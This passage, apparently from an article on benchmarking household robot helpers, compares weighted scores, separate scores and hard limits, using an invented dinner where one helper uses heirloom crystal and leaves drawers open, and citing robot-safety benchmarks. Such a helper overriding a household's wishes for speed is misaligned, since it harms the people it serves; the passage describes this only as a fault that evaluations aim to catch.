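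Such a study could also mislead because people who volunteer to live with a robot's cameras probably worry less about privacy than those who refuse. The two periods may differ for reasons unrelated to the helpers, such as guests staying during one of them, so half the homes should start with one helper and half with the other. Researchers could use real homes mainly to find out which wants matter, then write those wants into simulated people for everyday testing.

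### One score, several scores or limits?

Once a test measures more than one want, researchers have to decide how to combine the results. The simplest way is a weighted score. For the invented dinner, suppose the score is Watch-And-Help's reward minus 0.10 for using the crystal and 0.01 for each open drawer. The penalty for the crystal is then worth 25 steps of waiting. The alternatives are to report each result separately, or to set a limit that no helper may cross:

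| Method | Helper A | Helper B | Which is better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed and placement only | 0.76 | 0.68 | A |
| One weighted score | 0.76 − 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.61 | 0.68 | B |
| Separate scores | 0.76; crystal used; five drawers open | 0.68; crystal untouched; no drawers open | It depends on the household |
| Limit: the crystal stays in the cabinet | Fails | 0.68 | B |

**A weighted score** gives a clear ranking but lets a helper offset ignoring someone's wishes by working quickly. If A finished in 40 steps, it would score 0.69 and beat B, even though it had still put the crystal on the table. Leaving ten drawers open would also count as much against a helper as using the crystal, which few people who treasure it would accept.

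Someone has to choose the weights, and households would choose differently. Suppose half of them would set the crystal penalty at 0.20 and the other half at zero. A would score 0.51 in the first group and 0.71 in the second, so B is better for the first group and A for the second. A benchmark that uses the average penalty of 0.10 ranks B first for both groups.

**Separate scores** keep this information. In *SafeStage* (2026), which tests robots before, during and after they move an object, 23.9% of all runs completed the task but broke a safety requirement. A success rate would count these runs as successes. According to the paper, a single overall score also can't show at which stage a robot tends to fail.

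Separating successful runs from failed ones also helps. In *SafeManip* (2026), between 29% and 42% of runs on one set of tasks broke at least one safety rule, depending on the robot's control model. Failed runs were riskier than successful ones each time a safety rule came into play, but successful runs broke rules too. For the dinner, separate scores would show a buyer that A is quick and careless with heirlooms. The buyer would still have to decide which helper to buy, and a developer could advertise whichever score looks best.

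**A limit** prevents speed from making up for a serious fault. *MANIGUARD* (2026) writes limits in temporal logic, which works much like PDDL3's trajectory constraints. In one task, a robot must always keep a jar upright and never drop it. IS-Bench's safe success rate works as a limit too. If using the crystal breaks a limit, A fails even if it lays the table in 10 steps.

Limits suit harms that a person would not accept in exchange for a faster dinner, such as a smashed heirloom or a search of a private drawer. They are too strict for a drawer left open, because the helper would then fail for that just as it would for breaking a glass. Limits can also conflict with the task. If the only clean glasses are off limits, the helper has to wash others, ask, or leave the table unfinished, and the test should accept at least one of these. When members of a household disagree, a limit lets the strictest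 person overrule the others.

A few successful runs are also weak evidence that a helper respects a limit. A helper that broke a glass at a quarter of dinners would have about a 6% chance of getting through ten dinners without breaking any.

For most homes, it makes sense to combine a few limits chosen by the household with separate scores for everything else. A developer that needs a single ranking can apply the household's own weights to the helpers that pass. But limits and weights work only for things the test measures, so helper A passes if the test doesn't specify which glasses are the crystal. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) makes the same point about robot safety, where the evidence can be no better than the formula, cost function or predicate behind it.

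Asking the person for their own verdict can cover part of this gap. After dinner, a researcher could ask the person whether they would let the helper lay the table the same way tomorrow, and report the answer next to the other scores. If the person says no because of the glasses, the researcher can add a limit concerning the glasses to the next test.
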